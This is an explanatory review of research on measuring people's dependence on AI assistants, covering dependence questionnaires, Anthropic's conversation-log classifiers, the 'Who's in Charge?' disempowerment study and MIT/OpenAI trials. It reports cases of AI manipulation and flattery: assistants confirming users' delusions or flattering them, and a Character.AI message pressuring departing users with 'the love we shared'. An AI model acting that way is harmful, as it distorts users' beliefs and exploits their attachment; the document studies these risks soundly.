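Researchers usually accept a Cronbach's alpha above 0.7. The instrumental group has an alpha of 0.84, from six items with an average correlation of 0.47. Twenty items with an average correlation of only 0.2 would give 0.83, so a long scale can look consistent even when its items have little in common. A short scale can also look consistent if its items repeat each other. Two of the relationship items begin "It helps me feel less alone", and they have the highest loadings in the scale (0.94 and 0.93). Yankouskaya and colleagues conclude that relief from loneliness and a reduced need for other people are central to this kind of dependency, but people would probably answer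 two such similar sentences alike even if that were not true.

A high alpha also doesn't guarantee that Ruth would give the same answers on Thursday as on Tuesday. Yankouskaya and colleagues couldn't check this because they surveyed each person only once.

Researchers also compare a new scale with existing ones. Scores should rise with measures of related properties, which is called *convergent validity*. Instrumental scores on LLM-D12 were higher among people who trusted their model more, liked AI more and scored higher on a test of internet addiction, roughly as one would expect of a measure of dependence. Scores should also be distinguishable from measures of other properties, which is called *discriminant validity*. The two halves of LLM-D12 barely pass one test of this, because the instrumental items share 50.4% of their variation with their own factor, only slightly more than the 50.3%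 that the two factors share with each other. Other tests separated the halves more clearly, and a model with a single factor fitted much worse. The distinction is probably real, but people who score high on one kind of dependency tend to score high on the other.

Other researchers have since translated the scale. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* gives alphas of 0.86 for the instrumental items and 0.85 for the relationship items. The alphas were 0.84 and 0.91 in Britain, and 0.85 and 0.90 for an Arab version. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) also tests two groups of items, but marks one relationship item as a candidate for removal. The items therefore seem to belong together in several languages, though the same score might still mean different things in different countries.

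### What a dependence score means

Suppose Ruth fills in LLM-D12. She rates the instrumental items 4, 2, 5, 5, 5 and 3, for an average of 4.0, compared with 3.5 in the British sample. On the relationship items, she gives 4 to sharing details of her private life, because of the evening she spent on the quarrel with her friend. She gives 3 to "I use it solely as a tool", which is scored as 4 because agreeing with that item means less dependency. She gives 1 or 2 to the others. Her average for the relationship items is 2.3, close to the sample's 2.4.

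Ruth's scores don't depend on whether she checked every figure in her client's accounts or none of them, or on whether the assistant's advice was good. One instrumental item is about turning to the model for decisions that a person could make alone with some effort, but doing so is sensible if the model makes better decisions. Only two of the six instrumental items are about being without the model, although how a person responds to that is what separates dependence from ordinary reliance.

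Yankouskaya and colleagues accept part of this, writing that dependency on language models does not necessarily indicate dysfunction and may reflect a level of reliance that could become a problem in some contexts. The shopkeeper who gladly gave up writing French letters could have a high instrumental score without having a problem. On this view, a high score is a reason to ask someone more questions.

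Researchers use the word "dependence" to mean different things, which has caused confusion across the field. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use published between 2023 and 2025. Some studies of dependence defined it as addiction, others as compulsive use or over-reliance, and several did not define it. The questions researchers asked often did not match the property they said they were measuring.

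Dagnino and colleagues therefore sorted the evidence by what the questions covered. Scores for addiction or compulsive use were associated with depression, loneliness, social anxiety and low self-esteem. Scores for over-reliance in thinking were associated with academic stress and trust in AI. Emotional dependence was associated with loneliness, anxious attachment and a tendency to see the AI as human. Combining these studies because they all have "dependence" in the title would mean averaging results about different things.

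### Borrowing from addiction research

Many scales start from six symptoms that the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed for behavioural addictions. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience) and changes their mood. They need more and more of it to get the same effect (tolerance), and they feel bad when they can't do it (withdrawal). It causes conflict with other people or duties, and they return to it after trying to stop (relapse).

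Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, combined this list with interviews of 31 Chinese students who rated themselves as highly dependent on conversational AI. They then wrote 51 items, tested them on 547 students and kept 20, in four groups. *Uncontrollability* covers frequent and growing use. *Withdrawal symptoms* covers feeling bad when the AI is unavailable, for example during a server crash. *Mood modification* covers using AI to feel better, and *negative impact* covers conflict with other people and declining social skills. In a new sample of 687 students, the four groups fitted the answers reasonably well (0.92).

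Chen and colleagues criticised earlier scales for missing what is special about AI, such as people handing over their thinking to it. They wrote four items about this, but the final scale has no separate group for the topic.

They then gave the scale to another 892 students along with measures of distress. Total scores correlated at 0.74 with difficulties in friendships and 0.43 with depression. The friendship correlation is partly due to overlapping questions, since the negative impact items already concern trouble with other people. Those items had the highest correlation with friendship difficulties (0.78). Uncontrollability and mood modification correlated much more weakly with depression (0.25 and 0.27), and hardly at all with wellbeing (0.06 and 0.05). All the answers came from a single survey, so they can't show whether dependence made students unhappy or unhappy students turned to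 AI.

A 27-item scale for university students, released in 2026, covers both symptoms of addiction and cheating. Some items are about feeling restless without AI or using it to escape stress, while others are about breaking course rules or submitting AI-assisted work without disclosing it. Its designers found five groups of items in the answers of 543 students. When they tested these groups on another 571 students, the fit index was 0.88, just below the usual minimum. The total score is hard to interpret because a student who calmly breaks the rules can get the same total as one who panics when the AI is down.

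Some people describe their own use as addiction, which is the best argument for borrowing addiction criteria. *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis of online forums that found three types of addiction, each with its own route to recovery. Neuroscience News lists them as escape into role-play and fantasy, emotional attachment to a chatbot, and endless cycles of questions and answers. According to its summary, the researchers found all six components, including damaged relationships and failed attempts to quit.

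A scale that only measures reliance on bad advice would miss people who post about chatbot addiction, because someone can spend every night in a role-play without acting on a wrong answer. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* quotes researchers who say that work on AI's harms has mainly been about over-reliance in decisions. People who post about their addiction have already decided that they have a problem, so their posts show that such experiences exist, but not how common they are among users in general.

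Even a failed attempt to quit is not always a symptom of dependence. Neuroscience News describes a message from the companion service Character.AI that warned people deleting their accounts they would lose "the love we shared". If someone returns because of that message, the company's design is partly to blame.

Yankouskaya and colleagues oppose borrowing clinical criteria. They warn that these could make sensible behaviour look like an illness, because people can use a model for efficiency or support without losing control. For example, Ruth's answers will look like signs of tolerance if she uses the assistant more each month because her firm gives her more clients, and like signs of withdrawal if she gets irritable when it goes down an hour before her manager's deadline.

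Their other argument, a statistical one, is weaker. They dropped several items that resembled symptoms of internet addiction, such as losing control of one's time, and they take this as a sign that dependency on language models differs from internet addiction. However, all seven items that failed their first check were reverse-worded, meaning that agreement counted as *less* dependency. Only one of the eight reverse-worded items made it into the final scale.

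The item about time was originally "I spend more time on LLM than originally planned". After a pilot test, the researchers changed it to the less confrontational "I spend exactly the time and have the conversations I need, without exceeding". People who read quickly or tend to agree with any statement answer reversed items like this one inconsistently, whatever the subject. An item about not noticing how much time one spends immersed in the model, worded in the normal direction, stayed in the scale.

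It seems best to use conflict and relapse from the addiction list and be wary of the rest. Someone who has repeatedly tried to cut down and failed, or who is losing friends over a chatbot, needs help whatever the condition is called. Neither feeling better after a conversation nor using an assistant more as it improves is a symptom by itself. Chen and colleagues cite social media research consistent with this, which found that salience and tolerance were peripheral to problematic use.

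### Scales that include good use

A low score is the best possible result on a scale of symptoms, and someone who never uses AI will get one too. Two scales for students also describe good use.

Hou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Measuring Undergraduate Students' Reliance on Generative AI during Problem-Solving*, surveyed students on a digital literacy course in Singapore about how they had used AI in particular activities. They found four groups of items in 800 responses about building a 3D maze, which involved coding:

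- *Reflective use* includes revising prompts, reading the answers critically and using AI to improve one's own first draft.
- *Cautious use* includes spotting errors and discarding some of the output.
- *Thoughtless use* includes copying the task description into the AI and pasting the answer without major changes.
- *Collaborative use* includes discussing the output with group mates and helping each other find errors.

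The groups adequately fitted another 730 responses about the maze and 1,173 about drafting a policy. Collaborative use is a welcome addition because few measures of reliance on AI advice cover whether people still turn to each other.

Reflective, thoughtless and collaborative use were all higher for the maze than for the policy. Students may have used AI more for the maze, both well and badly, which would explain why thoughtless use rose with reflective use instead of falling. The difference between the tasks also means that a score describes how students handled a particular task, and the same students could score quite differently a week later.

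Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, predicted four types of reliance from theory before they wrote any items, whereas Hou and colleagues had found their groups in the data and then named them. *Strategic* reliance is planned and critical. *Instrumental* reliance means handing over limited jobs, such as rephrasing. *Dependent* reliance means handing over most of the work and accepting the result. *Dialogic* reliance means developing ideas through back-and-forth conversation. Three academics reviewed the items, and 382 undergraduates at an American university then rated the remaining 20 from 1 to 7.

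The four predicted groups fitted the data poorly (0.80). Splitting strategic reliance into planning one's use of AI and evaluating its output raised the fit to an acceptable 0.92. Planning and evaluating correlated at only 0.30, so students who do one don't necessarily do the other.

| Group of items | Example | Average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic: critical evaluation | Verifying facts against authoritative sources | 5.1 |
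| Dialogic | Using AI as a brainstorming partner | 4.3 |
| Instrumental | Rephrasing or clarifying complex sentences | 3.9 |
| Strategic: deliberate use | Setting clear objectives before each session | 3.5 |
| Dependent | Accepting outputs by default | 2.6 |

Hossain and Nawmi also tested *measurement invariance*, or whether the items work the same way in different groups. The items did so for men and women, for students whose parents had and had not been to college, and for science and other students. Any difference between men's and women's average scores is therefore unlikely to come from reading the items differently.

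Hossain and Nawmi found that critical evaluation and dependent reliance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.09. This hardly supports their interpretation that vigilant evaluation and wholesale outsourcing are opposites, which should have a strong negative correlation. A student who says "I rarely question the accuracy" of AI suggestions ought to deny verifying facts, but the ratings hardly show this pattern.

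Differences in how much students use AI probably hide the relationship between critical evaluation and dependence. Students who rarely use AI have little reason to agree with items about either one, and heavy users can agree with both. Dialogic reliance scores partly reflect how much students use AI. Among students with the same score, the correlation between critical evaluation and dependence would be about −0.38, according to a rough calculation from the published correlations. Researchers who want to know whether people rely on AI well should therefore compare people who use it about equally often.

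A tendency to agree with everything would also hide the relationship. Across the whole survey, 28 of the 382 students gave unusually long runs of identical answers, and four gave the same answer throughout. The worst-fitting item, with a loading of 0.25, was about avoiding AI unless it served one's objectives, so it concerned restraint, like the reversed items in LLM-D12. If researchers keep removing such items because they fit badly, they will end up with scales on which anyone who agrees with every statement looks dependent.

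Hossain and Nawmi found that students with higher dependence scores also felt more capable as writers (a correlation of 0.64). This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that dependence is bad for them, because the item was about capability *with* AI and the study did not measure how well anyone wrote.

### What people don't notice or won't admit

On average, the students in the table reported a lot of checking and little dependence, and only 17 of the 382 had their highest score on the dependent items. These flattering answers may well be true. But Hossain and Nawmi also interviewed 14 of the students, and seven described handing over most of their work to AI at some point. One said, "I used to use AI to do almost all of my assignments." All seven spoke about it in the past tense, and none of the 14 admitted to doing so now.

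Perhaps these students had changed, or perhaps they found past faults easier to admit than current ones. University students probably know that the approved answer is to say they verify facts. Another interviewee used AI sparingly out of fear after a disputed accusation of cheating, and the scale could record this as deliberate planning. Hossain and Nawmi warn against using their scale to screen for misconduct, which would give students more reason to hide what they do.

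Honest answers can be wrong as well. A student can report that she rarely questions an assistant's answers only if she has noticed the habit. If she left a false date in an essay because it looked right, she has no lapse to recall. The software developers under time pressure, for instance, handed over more of their work but did not rate their mental effort any differently. Answers about feelings, such as unease or loneliness, are more reliable, since people usually know more about their own feelings than about errors they missed.

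The people who answer these questionnaires are also unusual. Of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, 20 were of college or university students and 17 came from China. LLM-D12 is an exception, but its participants were all 45 or younger and already heavy or dependent users. Items about essays and assignments would make little sense to the shopkeeper, and Ruth could answer them only by recalling her student days.

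Comparing people's survey answers with their behavior would expose some of these errors. Nearly all of the studies in the review relied on surveys, and only one used an observer's ratings. Hou and colleagues compared survey answers with chat histories, but only for students with high scores. That check would miss a student who pasted in the AI's answer and denied it, because her score for thoughtless use would be low.

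## Conversation logs from deployed assistants

The company that runs an assistant usually has a record of the conversation, even if a student denies having pasted in the assistant's answer. Companies hold millions of these records, from people working on their own tasks rather than taking part in an experiment. Because researchers can't read that many conversations, and most users wouldn't want them to, researchers take a sample, have a language model label each conversation, and publish only the totals.

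### From conversations to totals

The best-documented tool for analyzing conversation logs is Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how it works. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, such as whether the assistant ever pushes back on the user, and Claude answers them for every conversation in a random sample. The tool counts answers that are numbers or choices from a list, and it sorts answers written as sentences into clusters of similar ones, which Claude then describes. The tool drops clusters that contain too few people or conversations, and the researchers see only what is left.

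Nobody reads the underlying conversations, so a badly worded question can produce false results without anyone noticing. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude for each user's attitude to running. Claude has to answer every time, so it might report that a user who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer sitting down. Similarly, if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will report a fault in all of them unless "nothing" is a permitted answer.

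Claude's cluster descriptions also tend to make behaviour sound more harmful than it is, partly because Claude is instructed to name harms clearly. It may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore recommends using clusters to learn what a behaviour looks like, and fixed categories to estimate how common it is.

### Signs of checking

The AI Fluency Index, which Anthropic (2026) published in February, counts good habits in using AI. It starts from a list of 24 behaviours, including clarifying one's goal, checking facts and being honest about AI's role in finished work. Only 11 of them are visible in a chat. Anthropic ran a separate yes/no classifier for each of those 11 on 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026.

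In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one, which Anthropic calls iteration and refinement. These conversations contained an average of 2.67 other fluency behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. Their users were also 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to notice missing context. Anthropic concludes that people should treat a first reply as a starting point.

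These figures don't provide much support for that advice, though it may be good. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it is no surprise that most involved some refinement. Longer conversations also give people more chances to show any behaviour. Suppose users question Claude's reasoning in 2% of their messages, however long the conversation. The chance that they do so at least once in *n* messages is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 6% for three messages and 22% for twelve. Users in the longer conversations would seem almost four times as critical, even though they question Claude's reasoning at the same rate.

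The behaviours also overlap. Someone who tells Claude that it left something out has not accepted the first reply, and the conversation will nearly always count as iteration too. Researchers could correct for length by counting behaviours per message, but the overlap would remain. Anthropic cautions that the relationships are only correlations.

Its other main finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that users directed Claude's work more closely but checked it less when Claude produced a document, a piece of code or something similar, as it did in 12.3% of the conversations. Compared with ordinary chats, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. They were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1).

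With 1,209 of these conversations, sampling error could explain a gap of about three points at most. Conversation length probably doesn't explain the gap either, because users iterated more often when Claude was producing something, which should have given them more opportunities to check.

Users may have checked the work outside the chat, though. The obvious checks are to run the code or, for Ruth's summary, to open the client's accounts, and neither appears in the log. When she asks a factual question, the easiest check may be a follow-up question, which the log does record. The lower figures could mean that people trust polished work too readily, or only that they test it elsewhere. Anthropic mentions both possibilities and adds that factual precision matters less for some of these tasks, such as designing the look of an app. Screen recordings of even a few hundred users would help show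 which explanation is right.

### Signs of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?*, published by Sharma and colleagues in January 2026, looks for harm in about 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. It defines an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes people's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or leads them to act against their values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the classifiers mostly rate the *potential* for each kind of harm.

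Ruth's conversation about the unpaid loan could involve all three kinds of distortion. If the assistant tells her that her friend never intended to repay her, that is potential reality distortion, because it presents a guess as fact. If it calls the friend selfish, that is potential value judgement distortion. If it writes the whole message and Ruth sends it unchanged, that is potential action distortion, though a single message would probably rate as mild.

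The classifier's instructions don't count it as value judgement distortion if Ruth calls her friend selfish first and the assistant merely agrees, because the judgement was already hers. This exception is odd, because agreement can strengthen a judgement that she might soon have dropped. Sharma and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which people became less willing to repair a conflict after talking to an AI that flattered them.

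The classifiers also rate four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but may make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, reliance and dependency, and personal vulnerability. The table gives some rates from Anthropic's summary of the study, with examples based on the classifiers' definitions.

| Classifier | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Example of a severe case |
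|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |
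| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 | The user can't get through the day without Claude |

The severity levels cover very different behaviour, so a total that combined them all would mean little. Mild reality distortion can be as minor as failing to correct a mistaken statistic. Mild dependency covers habitual checking or some discomfort without the AI, and moderate dependency covers distress and difficulty functioning when it is unavailable.

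Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions varied widely by topic. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and below 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Rates for each topic are more useful than Claude's overall rate, which would fall if more programmers signed up, even if conversations about relationships stayed the same.

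Among the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependency, most users still had some human support but felt gaps that Claude filled. About a quarter had no other support, had become estranged from the people who could have given it, or had rejected it. These figures are rough because they come from cluster descriptions. They also don't show whether people lost their friends because they relied on Claude or turned to Claude because they had nobody else.

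Privacy rules limited the researchers to one conversation at a time, which seriously limits how well they could measure dependence. Someone who opens a new chat before every small decision may produce fifty ordinary-looking conversations a week, and is much harder to identify than someone who puts everything into one long chat. Heavy users also contribute more conversations to the sample, so 1 in 2,500 conversations doesn't mean 1 in 2,500 people.

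Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and, in some cases, acted on it. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then written things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message often won't return to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but false alarms would make the measured rates too high, and the researchers had only a handful of genuine cases to test these classifiers on.

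They tested the main classifiers more thoroughly. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with Claude's. Claude chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is fairly easy, since a program that rated everything "mild" would do so for every human rating except "severe".

The 50 conversations also came from user feedback and included extra cases that an earlier classifier had rated as severe. This is a sensible way to test whether Claude recognises serious cases, but it gives little evidence of how often Claude wrongly flags an ordinary conversation. Only one person rated the conversations, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed.

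### A rising trend and high ratings

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues studied trends using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise took place over several months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it. A shift towards riskier topics doesn't fully explain it either, because rates also rose within those topics.

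A change in who gives feedback, or why, could have the same effect. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month. Of these, 40 have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about faulty code. If a better model eliminates 300 of the complaints, the same 40 conversations will make up 5.7% of the total instead of 4.0%.

Some evidence suggests that rated conversations are unusual. Before applying the full classifiers, the researchers used a screening classifier to remove clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. It kept 22% of the rated conversations in a test but 7% of the ordinary ones in the main study. The trend could still be real, but the rated conversations are a poor basis for estimating its size.

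In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs up more often than average. Perhaps people enjoy being told that they are right, but some users may have been pleased for better reasons, such as receiving a clear plan when they were in distress. The study can't show how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply.

Whatever the reason, a high rating is weak evidence of healthy reliance. Companies have also used human ratings and comparisons to train assistants, which could reward the wrong behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's *preference models*, which predict which replies people will prefer, on 360 invented prompts. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering replies.

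Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values on Claude's advice. This is almost inevitable, because the classifier recognises such cases largely by expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice seldom give it a thumbs up. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief were still rated above average, which is more troubling. Presumably those users didn't know the belief was false, so asking people whether they endorse their reliance won't reveal this kind of harm.

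### Rare cases and false alarms

In an October 2025 post about how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure for severe attachment, 1 in 1,200 conversations (0.08%), because OpenAI counted people over a week and Anthropic counted conversations.

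Estimating anything this rare is difficult even with an accurate classifier. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are attached in the way the researchers mean, and that the classifier flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. (These accuracy figures are illustrative and are not OpenAI's.) It would correctly flag 1,350 users and wrongly flag 9,985 of the other 998,500, so only about 12% of its flags would be right.

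A researcher who simply counted the flags would report a rate of 1.13%, more than seven times the true one. Knowing the classifier's error rates would allow a correction:

share of true cases = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (1.1335% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.15%, which is the correct rate. But the correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate were 1.1%, the same 11,335 flags would imply about 380 true cases instead of 1,500.

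Measuring false alarms this precisely requires reading many conversations. If someone reads 50 ordinary conversations and the classifier flagged none of them, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. To be reasonably sure the rate is below 0.1%, they would need to read about 3,000 and find no false alarms. Even at 0.1%, only 57% of the flags in the example would be correct.

Removing irrelevant conversations first can increase the share of flags that are correct. In the disempowerment study, the first classifier discarded about 93% of ordinary conversations. In a test on rated conversations, it also wrongly discarded about 12% of those rated moderate or severe on any scale. If a first step worked equally well on the million users, about 73,500 would remain, including 1,320 of the true cases. The second classifier would then correctly flag 1,188 people and wrongly flag 722,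 so 62% of its flags would be correct. That share is probably too high, because the ordinary users who pass the first step are the ones the second classifier is most likely to flag wrongly.

False alarms also make changes harder to notice. If a new version of the assistant doubled the true cases from 1,500 to 3,000, the number of flags in the original example would rise only 12%, from 11,335 to 12,670. A company watching the total could easily miss this. With a million users, it could still tell a 12% rise from chance, provided that the false alarm rate had stayed the same. But seven out of eight flags would be wrong, which makes individual flags a bad basis for ranking or managing staff.

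### Letting outsiders ask the questions

So far the evidence in this area comes from companies studying their own products. A company can choose flattering questions and decline to publish unwelcome answers. In 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a Stanford study of what people delegate to Claude and how they treat the results. It used a classifier to rate each task by how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much harm an error could do. Among conversations that involved a task, 44% were rated "consequential", with tasks such as a delicate email to a client, and another 12% "high stakes", with tasks such as a contract that creates legal liability. Together these make up about 37% of all conversations,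 because 34% had no task to rate. Anthropic's announcement says that over half of Claude conversations involved delegating consequential tasks, but that is true only of conversations with a task.

In 72% of conversations, the person led and Claude assisted. In 18%, Claude did the work with little or no human input. People used Claude's output unchanged in 21% of the lowest-stakes tasks and 13% of the highest-stakes ones. This is encouraging because checking matters more when an error would do more harm.

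However, Shao and colleagues point out that some people who seem to use a reply unchanged will edit it later. Conversely, someone who asks for two rounds of changes and then pastes in the final version unread could be recorded as having adapted it.

Another result shows how hard these labels are to interpret. Users mainly asked Claude to explain its output or give more detail in 21% of high-stakes tasks, compared with 11% of consequential tasks. Shao and colleagues first treat this as a sign that people examine the output most closely when the stakes are highest. In their conclusion, they note that people also adapted and criticised the output less in these tasks, and they worry that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Both readings fit the data, because someone who asks what a contract clause means may be checking Claude's work or may be about to sign something they don't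 understand.

The group also studied conversations that ran into difficulty, which about half of them did. When users challenged Claude's reasoning, the classifier labeled the outcome productive 81.5% of the time, meaning that it led to clarification, refinement or learning. The user may still have ended up with the wrong answer. The people who asked a chatbot about air on the moon also got explanations, but the ranking it explained was wrong.

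Likewise, the classifier found Claude teaching something in about 47% of all conversations, but nobody tested what the users had learned.

Shao and colleagues checked the labels only lightly, testing each question on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. At first the classifier agreed with them 56% of the time, so they reworded the questions until it agreed every time. They measured that agreement on the conversations they had used to improve the questions, and even a perfect score on ten new ones would be compatible with an error rate of about 26%. They couldn't repeat the check on the Claude conversations because they weren't allowed to read them. Anthropic reports that some of the outside groups' questions worked well on WildChat, where use is more casual, but produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations.

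The Stanford study also excluded Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for delegating programming work. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so the study leaves out some of the heaviest delegation.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much time Claude Code saves. It had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compared this with the time the task actually took. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. Claude's estimates correlated with real completion times from an earlier study of developers. Like the offloading score, this method measures how much work people hand over but doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

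An Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude. In its early results, users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back more where it refused or disagreed. This could eventually help explain emotional attachment, but researchers can't tell from logs whether Claude's warmth improved people's moods or people in good moods got warmer replies. Neither METR nor the Oxford group had finished its write-up when Anthropic announced these results.

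The pilot partly answers the objection that companies study themselves. Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and information that would help people misuse Claude, but it had no other say in the findings. The groups may publish results inconvenient for the company. Anthropic has also released the totals it gave them, so other researchers can analyse the same data and reach different conclusions.

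Anthropic still had considerable influence. It chose groups it already had relationships with, helped them word their questions, paid for the analysis and ran it on its own servers with its own model. Its staff read every cluster description before sharing it, and edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, covering about 3% to 4% of the conversations. The company says it edited descriptions only where they revealed how users had got around its safeguards. It also withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions, because staff strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. That may well have been right, but outsiders can't confirm it without seeing the conversations.

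Outsiders also can't check the labels, which is the larger problem. An independent group might have chosen better questions than Anthropic would have, but it has to trust the same classifier's answers. Researchers could get around this by asking some users to donate their conversations, labeling those conversations by hand, and asking the users what they did next. Sharma and colleagues have published their classifier's instructions, so other researchers could test it this way, and other companies could run it on their own logs.

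Donated conversations would also help researchers learn about events that logs leave out. A log can show Ruth asking what to write to her friend, but not whether the two are still speaking a month later. OpenAI and MIT have begun to connect people's ChatGPT use with what they report about their lives.

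## Trials and follow-up studies of users' lives

A researcher can learn whether Ruth and her friend are still speaking a month later only by asking her more than once about her life outside the chat. Several groups have done this with hundreds or thousands of users. Some have also run experiments in which they changed the assistant people use or took it away. Much of this work is about whether people keep human sources of support.

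### Measuring human support

Many researchers start with a loneliness scale. The ULS-8, for example, has eight statements about things like feeling left out or having no one to turn to, and people rate how often each applies to them from 1 to 4. It measures a feeling, so people can score high or low regardless of how much company they have.

Other scales count people. The short form of the Lubben Social Network Scale asks how many relatives and friends someone hears from at least once a month, could talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. Each answer scores from 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine or more). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the result as "socialization", while *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Lubben scale to measure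 social support. "Social support" seems the better name, because someone could see all their friends half as often and still give the same answers.

Zhao and colleagues also sent participants short surveys on most days, asking how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising. Daily questions rely less on memory than monthly ones, but the number of people someone talks to doesn't show how close they are to any of them. A shop assistant can talk to a hundred customers in a day without having a friend to call in the evening.

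Asking people whom they turn to for help, and whether that has changed, would be more direct. Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with a friend. If the assistant helps her word a message to the friend and the two of them then talk it over, she is using it alongside people. If she asks it what to make of the quarrel when she would once have called her sister, she is using it in her sister's place. Both uses could take ten minutes and a similar number of messages, so usage data wouldn't distinguish them.

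AI could improve or worsen people's social lives. Zhao and colleagues point out that it may save time that people then spend with each other. It may also replace someone they would have asked, or take over a task that used to involve other people. Ruth, for example, might once have walked over to a colleague's desk to ask how to lay out a client summary and stayed to hear about his holiday, though neither of them would have thought of this as support.

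Anthropic asked 578 Claude users in interviews whether AI had changed their relationships, and 48% said it had not. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's 47-page report, lists other answers. Some users used AI alongside people, to work through their feelings or understand someone else (10%) or to prepare for a conversation (8%). Others now asked AI for help instead of other people (7%) or had replaced some of the emotional exchange they used to have with others (4%). These figures probably miss people who have stopped asking colleagues for help but haven't noticed the change.

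### Four weeks of assigned conversations

In spring 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI published a pair of linked studies. One was a randomised trial, in which Fang and colleagues asked people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person at random to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation:

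- The chatbot used text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive.
- The conversation was about a personal topic set for the day (such as what the participant was most grateful for), an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology), or anything the participant liked.

The researchers measured loneliness with the ULS-8 and socialising with the Lubben scale. They also used scales for emotional dependence (distress at being apart from the chatbot and feeling a need for it) and problematic use (excessive and compulsive use).

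People were randomly assigned to a version, so differences between the groups should be due to the versions. The groups differed most clearly in time spent, averaging 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice.

The other results are harder to interpret because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent. After this adjustment, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely than people who used text (by 0.04 for the neutral voice and 0.03 for the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 4). They were also less emotionally dependent (by 0.07 and 0.11, on a scale from 1 to 5). People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (by 0.03) but less emotionally dependent (by 0.06).

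Adjusting for time spent loses part of the benefit of randomisation, because the chatbot's version affected how long people talked. Among people who spent six minutes a day, for example, the adjustment compares unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users. If the keen text users were lonelier for other reasons, text will look worse than it is. Comparing everyone assigned to each version, however long they talked, would avoid this problem.

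On average, participants were a little less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, and they socialised a little less. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

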